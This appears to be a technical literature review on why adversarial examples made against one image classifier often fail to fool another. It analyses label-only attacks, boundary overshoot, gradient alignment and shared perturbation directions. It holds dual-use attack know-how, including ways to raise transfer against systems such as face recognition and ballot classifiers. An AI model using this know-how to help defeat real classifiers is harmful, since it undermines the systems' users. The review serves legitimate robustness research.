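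Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the effect of the image on a much larger scale. They took 19,025 ImageNet images that seven models, two of them vision transformers, all labelled correctly. They attacked these images with projected gradient descent, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the fast gradient sign method with momentum. An adversarial image made on any of the seven models could transfer to the other six, so each original image could transfer up to 42 times per attack. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

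The researchers also changed the images without attacking any model, by adding uniform or Gaussian noise or altering the contrast. For 9,615 images, about half, at least one of these changes altered the label given by at least one model. This does not mean that noise fools a given model half the time, because each image was tested with several changes on several models, and the limit of 38 steps out of 255 allowed plainly visible changes. Adversarial examples made from the images whose labels changed also transferred far more readily, so without a noise control, a transfer rate partly measures how fragile the chosen images are.

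Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and found that the highest and lowest transfer rates for a pair of models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. They warn that studies using different samples could reach conflicting conclusions. The warning is fair, but ordinary sampling error would produce a gap of about this size. For a rate near 50%, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples typically differ by about 12 points. Two samples picked at random would usually differ by much less.

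### Can an attacker predict transfer?

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters cannot in practice predict whether a given example will fool it. They therefore argue that transfer poses little threat where failure would have serious consequences for the attacker. For example, even an 80% chance of success would be too low for someone trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system undetected.

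To see how much the first model matters, they trained two VGG-19 networks that again differed only in their starting weights. They attacked both from the same 100 images with the same settings and tried each resulting pair of examples on 100 second networks. The two examples in a pair both succeeded or both failed in 80% of cases. After the researchers removed the examples that had fooled no second network, this agreement fell to 27%. Agreement on same-label transfer fell from 82% to 14%.

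Of every 100 comparisons, 80 agreed and 20 disagreed before filtering. The filter kept all 20 disagreements, and only 27% of the remaining comparisons agreed, so about 27 comparisons remained, of which about 7 agreed. The high overall agreement therefore came mostly from pairs in which neither example could fool anything. Removing those pairs was bound to lower the agreement, so 27% should not be compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Even so, when at least one example of a pair could fool something, retraining the first model usually changed the result.

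These counts also imply an average transfer rate of at most about 17% in this experiment, based on up to 7 joint successes plus half of the 20 disagreements. The earlier experiment, with the same dataset and kind of network, averaged 36%. The choice of images is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Perhaps some first models produce examples that transfer much better than others, in which case an average from a single first model is unreliable.

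An attacker who needs near certainty probably can't rely on predicting transfer. But if most of the variation lies between images, an attacker who is free to choose the image can improve the odds. The traveller at the airport can't do this, because they have only one face. Ozbulak and colleagues found a simple predictor, the ratio of a model's second-highest probability to its highest on the unaltered image. For projected gradient descent, the correlation between this ratio and the number of successful transfers was 0.58.

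### Why random forests failed so often

Katzir and Elovici measured their highest transfer rate between their least similar models. Adversarial examples made on the MNIST network transferred to 100 random forests at an average rate of 74%, compared with 8% for the retrained networks. The researchers describe the plotted rates as same-label rates, but the 8% is the ordinary transfer rate, so the 74% probably is too.

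If transfer came only from what the models share, the retrained networks should have been easier targets than the forests. One possible explanation is that almost any perturbation fools the forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which classifies an image by checking whether certain pixels exceed set thresholds. Much of an MNIST image is black background, so a tree may learn a threshold just above zero, and slightly brightening one pixel can then send the image down a different branch. A perturbation spread over the whole image could cross many such thresholds, regardless of its direction.

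The perturbations were probably large enough to do this. Even after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median perturbation in Chen and colleagues' MNIST tests amounted to a typical change per pixel of about 13 steps out of 255.

Katzir and Elovici also found a correlation of only 0.24 between an example's transfer rate to the networks and its transfer rate to the forests. This fits the idea that the forests fail for different reasons than the networks do, but the evidence is weak because most examples had transfer rates close to zero on the networks, which left little variation to correlate.

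The researchers did not test random noise, so the explanation remains a guess. Adding noise of the same lengths to the same 1,000 images would show how much of the 74% is due to the adversarial direction. If noise fooled the forests nearly as often, the 74% would be very weak evidence about what they have in common with the network.

### RayS, Triangle Attack and CGBA

Most comparisons of label-only attacks come from papers that propose a new attack and test it against older ones. *DTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a generator that learns what adversarial images look like from a set of examples, then produces new ones, often with no more than one query to the target.

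Their transfer test used eight convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each attack and first model, they chose 1,000 images on which the attack had succeeded within 500 queries and an L∞ limit of 16 steps out of 255, and tried the results on the other seven networks. The transfer rates ranged as follows:

| Attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 7.5% | 40.3% |
| Triangle Attack | 8.7% | 52.9% |
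| Bandits | 11.6% | 52.0% |
| DTA | 33.6% | 79.6% |

Triangle Attack, like RayS, uses only labels. The paper lists Bandits as a label-only attack too, but it uses scores.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues say that the older attacks cannot extract features that transfer because they rely on feedback from the model they query. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the comparison favors DTA. On CIFAR-10, DTA's generator learned from examples made with projected gradient descent on a ResNet-50, one of the eight networks in the test. DTA therefore starts with gradient information from a surrogate, while RayS and Triangle Attack start with none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching with labels.

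The choice of images may also distort the ranking of the older attacks. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, Triangle Attack succeeded on 23% of images within 500 queries, compared with 80% for RayS. If the researchers picked the 1,000 images separately for each attack, Triangle Attack's set would tend to contain images that are easier to attack, which could explain why it seems to transfer slightly better. The lowest transfer rates are also hard to interpret, because the paper requires the first model to label the original images correctly but mentions no such requirement for the second. The second model's ordinary errors could therefore account for part of a rate as low as 7.5%.

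In another test, the researchers made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images on a VGG-16 and tried them on four adversarially trained networks. These are the percentages that each network still classified correctly:

| Second model | Original images | RayS | Triangle Attack | CGBA | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.8 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 79.0 |
| Inception-v3, trained on examples from 3 models | 93.2 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
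| Inception-v3, trained on examples from 4 models | 91.3 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on examples from several models | 97.4 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 83.4 |

CGBA's examples lowered accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points, Triangle Attack's by 3 to 5 and RayS's by 6 to 10. These drops are transfer rates in Kurakin and colleagues' sense only if every example had first fooled the VGG-16, which may not have been the case. In the paper's main ImageNet test against a VGG-16, CGBA met the 16-step limit within 500 queries on only 36% of images, and RayS on 74%. CGBA may therefore appear to transfer poorly partly because some of its examples never fooled the first model.

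### Attacks that use scores

Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, ran a similar comparison, but with attacks that all use the model's scores. It mainly helps check whether poor transfer is specific to label-only searches. STBA moves an image's fine detail around instead of adding noise. The team made adversarial examples on eight networks for each of four datasets, with up to 1,000 queries per image, and tested them on the other networks. Half of the networks in each set were adversarially trained.

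STBA's highest transfer rate for any pair of networks was 74% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100, 57% on STL-10 and 73% on ImageNet. NPAttack, its closest rival, reached 66%, 84%, 47% and 26%. The researchers describe the other attacks as transferring poorly, so more detailed output from the model does not by itself make a perturbation transfer well. However, the highest rate among 56 possible pairs is weak evidence of the typical rate. The limits on the attacks also were not equivalent, because STBA restricts how far pixels move while most of its rivals restrict how much pixel values change.

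Examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made on ordinary networks. Studies that make their examples on different models could therefore report different transfer rates for the same attack.

### Transformers and other recent models

Most of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional designs from 2020 or earlier, and direct measurements on newer models are scarce. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested DTA on three vision transformers after training it only on examples from convolutional networks. Against one of them, ViT-32, it succeeded on 34% of images within 100 queries and 41% within 500. DTA could make many attempts per image, so these percentages are higher than the rate at which a single finished example would transfer.

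Acharya, Barnett and colleagues describe their November 2026 paper, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, as the first study of transfer between ballot classifiers. These models decide whether a ballot bubble in a small greyscale image is blank or filled. The eight models in the study include a vision transformer called CaiT.

Their results for CaiT allow a comparison between querying a model directly and relying on transfer. With an L∞ limit of 16/255, the label-only attacks RayS and ADBA each cut the transformer's accuracy to about 50%. The researchers also trained a VGG-11 surrogate on labels the transformer had assigned and ran a gradient attack on it with the same limit. None of the resulting examples fooled the transformer. Of five other gradient attacks on the surrogate, with different kinds of limit, four had no effect on the transformer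 and one lowered its accuracy to 94.6%. So attacks on a surrogate can fail to transfer even when the surrogate has learned from the target's answers. The comparison does not show how well RayS and ADBA examples transfer, because both attacks queried the transformer directly.

Acharya and colleagues report that some of the eight models resisted direct black-box attacks but misclassified adversarial examples made on other models. When a transferred example succeeds where a direct attack failed, the direct attack was probably weak and the model less robust than it appeared.

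For models that handle both images and text, current work concentrates on attacks designed to transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), for instance, is about highly transferable attacks on frontier multimodal models. There is little direct evidence on how often a perturbation from an ordinary label-only search on one such model would fool another.

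## Stopping at the first model's boundary

The simplest explanation for poor transfer concerns length. A label-only attack looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the first model, so the finished example lies barely past that model's boundary. If the second model's boundary is even slightly farther away in that direction, the example doesn't reach it. The argument has three premises:

1. These attacks minimise the length of the perturbation.
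2. The shortest perturbation that changes the first model's label ends on that model's boundary.
3. The second model's boundary crosses the same line at a different point.

The first premise is the attacks' stated aim. The second is true almost by definition. If a perturbation ended some way inside the wrong region, the attacker could shorten it a little and still get a wrong label, so it would not be the shortest. A search that stops early also ends near the boundary, because it has been moving along the boundary.

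A perturbation's overshoot is the distance it goes past the first model's boundary. DeepFool overshoots by about 2% of the perturbation's length. HopSkipJump leaves almost no overshoot, because halving a line 26 times locates the boundary to within one 67-millionth of the line's length.

The third premise, that the two models' boundaries differ, is hardly in doubt, since two models with the same boundaries would be the same classifier. But the premises don't show that examples fall short of the second boundary unless it is usually farther away than the first, by more than the overshoot.

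### The gap between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart two models' boundaries are along a single line. For a model f, an image x and a direction v of length 1, they define

D(f, v) = min{ε > 0 : f(x + εv) ≠ f(x)}

They call this a minimum distance, but it is the minimum in one direction only, like the g(v) of the ray searches. Another direction may reach the boundary much sooner. The distance between the boundaries of models f₁ and f₂ along the line is then

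|D(f₁, v) − D(f₂, v)|

One experiment used several kinds of model trained on MNIST. It took each adversarial direction from a single gradient step on the first model, then moved outwards along that direction in steps of 0.05 until each model's label changed. For two neural networks, the first network's boundary was at an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the original image. The average gap between that boundary and the second network's was 0.32, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained.

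Even if the adversarially trained network's boundary were always the farther one, its average distance would be only 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27. The researchers' perturbations had length 5, so on average they went 3.36 past the first boundary and at least 2.73 past the second. A perturbation that stopped at the first boundary's average distance of 1.64 might have to grow by 38% to reach the second.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a perturbation has to be only slightly longer than the minimum to transfer. That is fair for these networks, but the extra length needed was much greater when the first model was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. They suspect this was because of how their version of this classifier handled ten classes.

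A perturbation of length 5 is also large for MNIST. The typical change per pixel is about 46 steps out of 255. Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the perturbation is more than half that long.

### Nearer or farther

Because the definition takes an absolute value, it does not show which boundary is nearer, which matters for transfer. If two models are equally robust and the direction is unrelated to either of them, each model's boundary is equally likely to be the nearer one. About half of the examples that stop exactly at the first model's boundary should then already be past the second's.

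The direction of the perturbation depends a lot on the first model, because the attack searches for a place where that model's boundary is unusually near. The boundary may be near there partly because of something both models share, but also partly because of an accident of the first model's training. That accident is no reason to expect the second model's boundary to be unusually near too, so it will tend to be farther away.

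A toy calculation shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose that the search compares k directions and takes the one in which the first boundary is nearest. Suppose also that the distances to the two boundaries have the same distribution but are independent. The second model's distance in the chosen direction is then just one more draw, and the chance that it is smaller than the smallest of the k others is 1/(k + 1). If the distances are correlated and follow a normal distribution, the chance is higher but still below half:

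| Directions compared | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 20% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 23% |

A real search moves continuously, so it is unclear what value of k would describe it. The table shows only that a careful search can reduce the rate to well below half even when the two models are very similar.

So far this is only an argument. A direct test would average the signed difference D(f₂, v) − D(f₁, v) over many images, both in directions that an attack found on f₁ and in directions that don't depend on either model. If the selection effect is real and the two models are equally robust, the average should be clearly positive in the attack's directions and close to zero in the others. Tramèr and colleagues took measurements in both kinds of direction, including the direction towards the nearest test image of another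 class, but they report only the absolute gaps.

Katzir and Elovici's retrained networks come close to testing for a selection effect. The networks differed only in their starting weights, so there was no systematic reason for the first network's boundaries to be nearer than the others'. The examples ended very close to the first network's boundary, so without a selection effect about half of them should have transferred. Only 8% did on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

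This shortfall is hard to explain without a selection effect, although the first network may by chance have been easier to fool than the others. The rates also don't measure how far short of the second boundary the failed examples fell.

A difference in robustness between the two models also affects transfer. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, give the example of a robust first model and a weak second one. Fooling the robust model takes a large perturbation, which will probably fool the weak model too, even if its direction is poor. If the first model is weak and the second is robust, the perturbation is small and the transfer rate is low. A transfer rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the direction was good.

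### Raising the confidence parameter

If examples fail to transfer because they stop too close to the first model's boundary, pushing them deeper into the wrong region should help. Carlini and Wagner tried this with their gradient attack by raising its confidence parameter κ, which sets the required margin between the logits.

If the score difference is linear, g(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest perturbation that reaches a margin of κ has length (|g(x)| + κ)/‖w‖. The attack therefore goes κ/‖w‖ past the boundary.

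Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST training data, and attacked the first with values of κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's larger logits can't explain the difference, because κ applies to the logits of the undistilled network.

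This is the clearest evidence that overshoot matters, so Carlini and colleagues advise testing transfer with examples that the first model misclassifies with high confidence. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overshoot, because raising κ can improve the perturbation's direction as well as push it further past the boundary. On a curved boundary, the shortest perturbation with a large margin may point in a different direction from the shortest one with no margin.

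The effect was also less reliable outside MNIST. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested adversarial images on commercial image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service, and the attack produced about a quarter fewer examples.

The overshoot from a given κ depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles ‖w‖ without moving the boundary, so the same κ produces half the overshoot. A value of κ that works for one network may therefore be far too small for another. For this reason, the researchers also measured the gap between the top two classes after the softmax, which is less sensitive to scale, and found that transfer rose almost linearly with this gap.

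### Larger perturbations

Perturbation size has a similar effect in query attacks. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* describes an attack that sees the model's logits, so it has more information than a label-only attack, though no gradients. It starts with random vertical stripes that change each value by the full L∞ limit, then mutates and recombines them until the label changes. These are the transfer rates between ImageNet networks, which varied with the pair of networks:

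| L∞ limit, in 8-bit steps | Lowest transfer rate | Highest transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5% | 28.5% |
| 12 | 30.0% | 61.5% |
| 18 | 46.5% | 81.5% |
| 24 | 59.0% | 90.0% |

Like a boundary-following attack, the attack stops at the first success, but it does not then return to the boundary. Because it starts at the edge of the budget, a larger budget can leave the example well past the boundary.

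The trend fits the overshoot explanation, but there is also a more mundane one. At a limit of 24, the median attack on each network took one query, so the first set of random stripes was usually enough. A pattern that fools one network before any search may well fool most networks. At a limit of 6, the medians ranged from 77 to 276 queries, so the attack had to search, and transfer was poor.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* ran into the same difficulty. Across the attacks it tested, the cloud services' misclassification rate correlated with the L2 length of the perturbation at more than 0.8. The researchers then randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, about 25 steps on the 8-bit scale, trying up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled their surrogate. The services misclassified between 16.5% and 39.1% of the resulting images, more than for many of the gradient attacks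 with the same L∞ limit.

Keeping only noise that fools a surrogate is still a weak form of selection. The researchers didn't report how often the services failed on noise that had not fooled the surrogate, and the services would have made some of the errors on the original images anyway. As with the random forests, a control with unselected noise of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from damaging the image.

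### How much overshoot is enough?

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon removed the stopping rule. They took a direction from an attack on one model and lengthened the perturbation along that direction until it fooled a second model. They used 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that every model classified correctly, and left out pairs of models with similar architectures.

Their score compares the length required with two reference points. A score of 1 means that the borrowed direction does as well as a gradient attack on the second model itself, and 0 means that it does only as well as label-only attacks with 2,000 queries. A negative score is worse still. The scores below are for a single first model, either the best one for each image or one picked by the researchers' selection method, which needs only 200 queries to the second model:

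| Attack on the first model | Best first model | Selected first model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.03 | −0.34 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| DI, an attack designed to transfer | 0.52 | 0.40 |

DeepFool's directions therefore did badly even with unlimited overshoot. Against one of the networks, a direct gradient attack fooled the model on half of the images with a typical change of 0.19 steps per value, while label-only attacks needed 9.7 steps to do the same. A score near zero on that network would mean that perturbations were about 50 times as long as the direct attack's. On MNIST, the gap between two boundaries was only 20% to 38% of the distance to the first.

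The scores are based on average lengths, so a few very difficult images can lower them. When an image needed only a small perturbation to fool the second model, DeepFool's direction often beat DI's. Some examples probably fail because they stop a little too soon, but many others on ImageNet would have failed even with a modest overshoot.

The label-only reference point is also weaker than it looks. Maho and colleagues say these attacks converge within 2,000 queries, but in other comparisons SurFree's perturbations keep getting shorter well after that. More queries would have lowered every transfer score.

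### The stopping rule and label-only access

This explanation isn't specific to attacks that use only labels. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0 have full access to gradients, but they also stop just past the first model's boundary. If the explanation is right, their examples should transfer poorly too.

When *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested object recognition on cloud services, three attacks that minimise the length of the perturbation had the lowest misclassification rates: DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, and the older method that Szegedy and colleagues used. With ResNet surrogates, their rates were about 12 percentage points below that of the fast gradient sign method. With VGG surrogates, DeepFool's rate was about 22 points below that method's.

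The researchers suggest that the stronger attacks transfer badly because they use too much information about the surrogate. The length of the perturbations is at least as good an explanation. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the full L∞ limit, so its perturbations have close to the greatest L2 length possible within that limit.

Tramèr and colleagues saw a larger difference on MNIST. They tried a method that searches only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. This method can find smaller perturbations than a single gradient step, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. Restricting the search to one linear region may also have affected the perturbations' direction, so their length may not account for the whole difference.

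Attacks designed to transfer usually have a different goal. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) poses the problem as optimising a loss on the surrogates within a fixed L∞ budget. Under this objective, stopping at the boundary has no advantage while some of the budget remains.

A label-only attacker can also overshoot, without further queries, by multiplying the finished perturbation by a number s greater than 1. The extra length needed to get a given distance past the boundary depends on the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal. Suppose the first model's boundary is flat and at a minimum distance of r*, and the finished perturbation has length r. Stretching the perturbation adds (s − 1)r to its length but moves the perturbed input only (s − 1)r* past the boundary, measured along the normal.

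If the second model's boundary is parallel to the first and 20% farther from the original image, any perturbation that ends at the first boundary has to grow by 20% to reach the second. For a perturbation that points straight at the boundary, whose length is the minimum distance r*, that is an extra 0.2r*. For one ten times as long, it is an extra 2r*. An attacker who stops the search early therefore has to add much more to the perturbation to reach the second boundary, and the result may no longer be small enough to escape notice.

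## Boundaries that face different ways in different models

If two models have parallel decision boundaries, a perturbation that crosses the first model's boundary needs only a little extra length to cross the second's. If the boundaries face different ways, a perturbation that points straight at the first may run almost alongside the second, and the attacker may have to make it many times longer to cross both.

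### Two flat boundaries

Suppose both boundaries are flat and lie at minimum distances r₁ and r₂ from the original image. Let n₁ and n₂ be their normals, each of length 1 and pointing towards the wrong label, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. A perturbation that ends exactly on the first boundary is δ = r₁n₁ + t, where t is its component along that boundary. It moves the input towards the second boundary by

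δ·n₂ = r₁ρ + t·n₂

If t is noise left over from a label-only search, it has no particular relation to n₂, and its contribution is typically about ‖t‖/√d, forwards or backwards. For a photograph with 150,528 values and a t ten times as long as r₁, that is 0.026r₁. With ρ = 0.2 the other term is 0.2r₁, so the noise adds almost nothing. To reach the second boundary, the attacker has to multiply the whole perturbation by about

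r₂/(r₁ρ)

If the distances are equal and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 5. If ρ is zero or negative, lengthening the perturbation in the direction n₁ doesn't help, as long as the boundary stays flat.

As with parallel boundaries, the factor doesn't depend on t, so leftover noise reduces transfer mainly by making the perturbation longer. Suppose both distances are 1, ρ is 0.2, and the perturbation may be no longer than 6. Reaching the second boundary then takes a factor of 5, with or without noise. A perturbation that points straight at the first boundary has length 1, so an attacker can multiply it by 5 and stay within the limit. A perturbation with 1 unit along the normal and 3 parallel to the boundary is already 3.16 long, so the attacker can multiply it by only 1.9, which moves the input 0.38 of the way to the second boundary. Noise should therefore lower transfer a lot in studies that cap the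 length, and much less in studies that only test whether some multiple of the perturbation works.

Linear models have flat boundaries, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer between two such models depends directly on how similar they are.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients

Researchers usually estimate ρ for real networks by comparing the models' loss gradients at the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to scale each model's gradient to length 1, take the dot product, and average over many images. The result is ρ if the boundaries are flat, but if they curve, the gradient at the original image may differ from the boundary's normal where the perturbation crosses it.

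In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and was highest for two ResNets that differ mainly in depth. The researchers call the gradients almost orthogonal, which is fair, but these cosines are still roughly 4 to 15 times the 0.0026 typical of a random direction. Positive and negative values also offset each other in the averages, so the cosines on individual images could be larger.

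With ρ at 0.02 and equal distances, the lengthening factor is 50. A perturbation that barely fools one network should then almost never fool another, while a much longer one in the same direction often should. That is roughly what happened when the researchers tried perturbations from each network on the other four:

| Perturbation | Typical change per value, in 8-bit steps | Images the second network misclassified |
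|---|---|---|
| Short, from an iterative gradient attack | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Long, from the same attack | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| One gradient step | about 23 | 75% to 93% |
| Gaussian noise | about 24 | 14% to 33% |

The single gradient step is the most useful row because its direction is the first network's gradient at the original image. Changing each value by 23 steps gives a perturbation about 36 units long. At a cosine of 0.02, that moves the input about 0.7 units towards the second network's boundary, well past the 0.13 used earlier as the minimum distance for a ResNet-50. Noise of the same length typically moves it only 0.09 units, and a short perturbation of 1.9 units along the gradient moves it only 0.04. The minimum distance comes from a different experiment, and no real boundary stays flat for 36 units, but the calculation explains why only the long gradient perturbations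 transferred well.

At cosines this low, the noise left over from the search is no longer negligible. After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about 20 times the minimum distance. Its sideways part would typically move the input about 0.05r₁ towards or away from the second boundary, compared with 0.02r₁ from the part along the normal. The chance that such a perturbation moves the input towards the second boundary is therefore not much better than even.

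Lengthening a perturbation doesn't always make it transfer. ResNet-152 eventually misclassified every image perturbed along VGG-16's gradient, but some images may have needed changes of up to 81 steps per value. As the perturbation of one image grew, ResNet-152's label switched from correct to wrong and back, then repeated the cycle.

### Why the boundaries still look aligned

Liu, Chen and colleagues also plotted the five networks' boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish. They used a plane through the image in pixel space, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The boundaries formed similar closed curves, which the researchers concluded "align with each other very well". This seems hard to reconcile with the networks' nearly orthogonal gradients.

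The choice of slice partly explains this. A second network's flat boundary cuts the slice in a straight line, whose angle depends only on the cosines between n₂ and the two axes. These are about 0.02 for VGG-16's gradient and 0.0026 for the random direction, so the line is typically within about 7 degrees of where VGG-16's own flat boundary would be, perpendicular to its gradient. Any network whose gradient points even slightly in the same direction as VGG-16's will therefore look aligned with it, because the picture can't show the part of n₂ that lies outside the slice, which is nearly all of it.

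In the picture, VGG-16 has a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct region, which the other networks lack, though its outer boundary lies close to theirs. An attack that minimises the length of the perturbation could stop in that hole. The researchers suggest that such holes partly explain why tiny perturbations exist but transfer badly. The picture covers only one slice for one image, so it doesn't show how common the holes are.

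Comparing gradients at a single point may also understate how much the networks have in common. Suppose each network's gradient combines a shared direction with an independent part. If each gradient has cosine a with the shared direction, two networks' gradients have cosine a² with each other. For a measured cosine of 0.02, a is about 0.14. An attacker who knew the shared direction could then cross a network's boundary with a perturbation about 7 times the minimum distance, instead of the 50 times needed along another network's gradient.

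Some of the independent part is probably noise that varies over short distances. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran a gradient attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 and randomly resized the image at each step, in effect combining gradients from many altered copies. This raised the average misclassification rate of four other ImageNet networks from 44.0% to 58.6%. When they ran the attack on an adversarially trained network instead, resizing lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest that this network's gradients had little noise to average away, so resizing only added distortion, but they don't consider this explanation established.

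The long perturbations made on VGG-16 often led other networks to the same mistake. When two networks both misclassified one of these examples, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although there were 999 possible wrong labels. It was much harder to make a second network give a label chosen in advance, and targeted examples of similar length did so at most 4% of the time.

### Separating alignment from length

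If gradients align better in one family of models than in another, the advantage may show up only when perturbations are long enough. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared 50 versions of flyvis, a motion-detecting network based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, with six convolutional networks for the same task. An attack succeeded if it turned the model's estimate of the direction of motion by more than 90 degrees.

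Gradients were more alike among the flyvis models (average cosine 0.14) than among convolutional networks of the same size. Yet when Dhawan scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled its own model, only 15% transferred between flyvis models, compared with 29% between the convolutional networks. When all perturbations had the same fixed size, 61% transferred between flyvis models and 50% between the convolutional networks. Two families are too few to establish a rule, but their ranking can change depending on whether it is based on the shortest perturbations or longer ones.

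*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the alignment in toy networks. These networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the attacks exploit the overlap. How similarly networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features depended on the correlations in the data. Transfer averaged 98% when the arrangements were most alike, 33% in an intermediate case and 5% when the features were uncorrelated. The study also proves that rotating a network's internal arrangement leaves the best attack directions unchanged, so two networks can have quite different internal values and still be vulnerable to the same attacks.

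### Counting shared directions

Cosine similarity compares only one direction from each model. Tramèr and colleagues instead counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fooled one network, and how many of those also fooled a second network.

Their method starts from the gradient of the loss on the first network. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation of fixed length raises the loss by the required amount only if its cosine with the gradient is at least some value α. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can meet this condition. The method reaches this limit by setting k to 1/α², rounded down, and choosing k perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. With 44 directions, each is about 81 degrees from the gradient.

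These are the averages on MNIST for perturbations of length 5, which is large for that dataset:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fooled the first | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the second | 89% | 63% |

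About 56% of the directions transferred between the two fully connected networks, but only 15% between the two convolutional ones. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions describes only the small, fully connected pair.

The mixtures transferred better than the separate directions. If the researchers combined the directions with positive weights, this is because the parts perpendicular to the gradient partly cancel, so a mixture lies much closer to the gradient than any one direction does.

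The counts also depend on how long the perturbations can be. For a flat boundary at distance r*, at most (5/r*)² mutually perpendicular perturbations of length 5 can cross it, so doubling the length would quadruple the limit. The average distance in the related experiment on boundary gaps was 1.64, which would give a limit of 9. The average of 44 may be higher because the most vulnerable images had more than 200 directions each, because the two experiments used different networks, or because the boundaries were not flat.

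On the first fully connected network, the search confined to the exactly linear region found far fewer perpendicular directions, an average of 2.58, of which 0.45 transferred. For 70% of the images, none transferred. The number of shared directions an attacker finds therefore depends on the search as well as on the two models.

### A shared perturbation that the search may miss

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that two accurate models must share some adversarial perturbations, under certain assumptions about the data. They assume that a smooth generator produces every image from a latent vector, a list of independent Gaussian numbers. In the simplest version, smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance s changes the image by at most Ls, for some constant L.

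Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share q of the generated images, and that no class is too common: its share plus q must not exceed one half. Then the probability that a random image has a perturbation of length η or less that changes both classifiers' labels is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) − 2q

For η = 2L and q = 0.05, this is about 73%. For η = 3L it is about 89%.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, nearly every point lies fairly close to any region that holds at least half the probability. It assumes that the latent vectors of images that neither classifier labels "cat" form such a region. Most images that both classifiers label "cat" therefore have a latent vector close to one in that region. Because the generator is smooth, the two corresponding images are also close, and the difference between them is the shared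 perturbation.

The perturbed image is another one that the generator could have produced, and the proof does not rule out that it actually shows a dog. It counts as adversarial only if it is so close to the original that a person would still see a cat. The theorem is therefore informative about adversarial examples only when L is small compared with the typical length of an image.

An existence theorem also gives little information about which perturbation an attack on one model will find. In the flat example with equal distances and ρ = 0.2, the shortest perturbation that crosses both boundaries points midway between the two normals. Its length is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the minimum distance, or about 29% more. An attack that queries only the first model gets no information about the second boundary, so it moves toward n₁ instead, and the resulting perturbation must be made five times as long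 to reach the second boundary.

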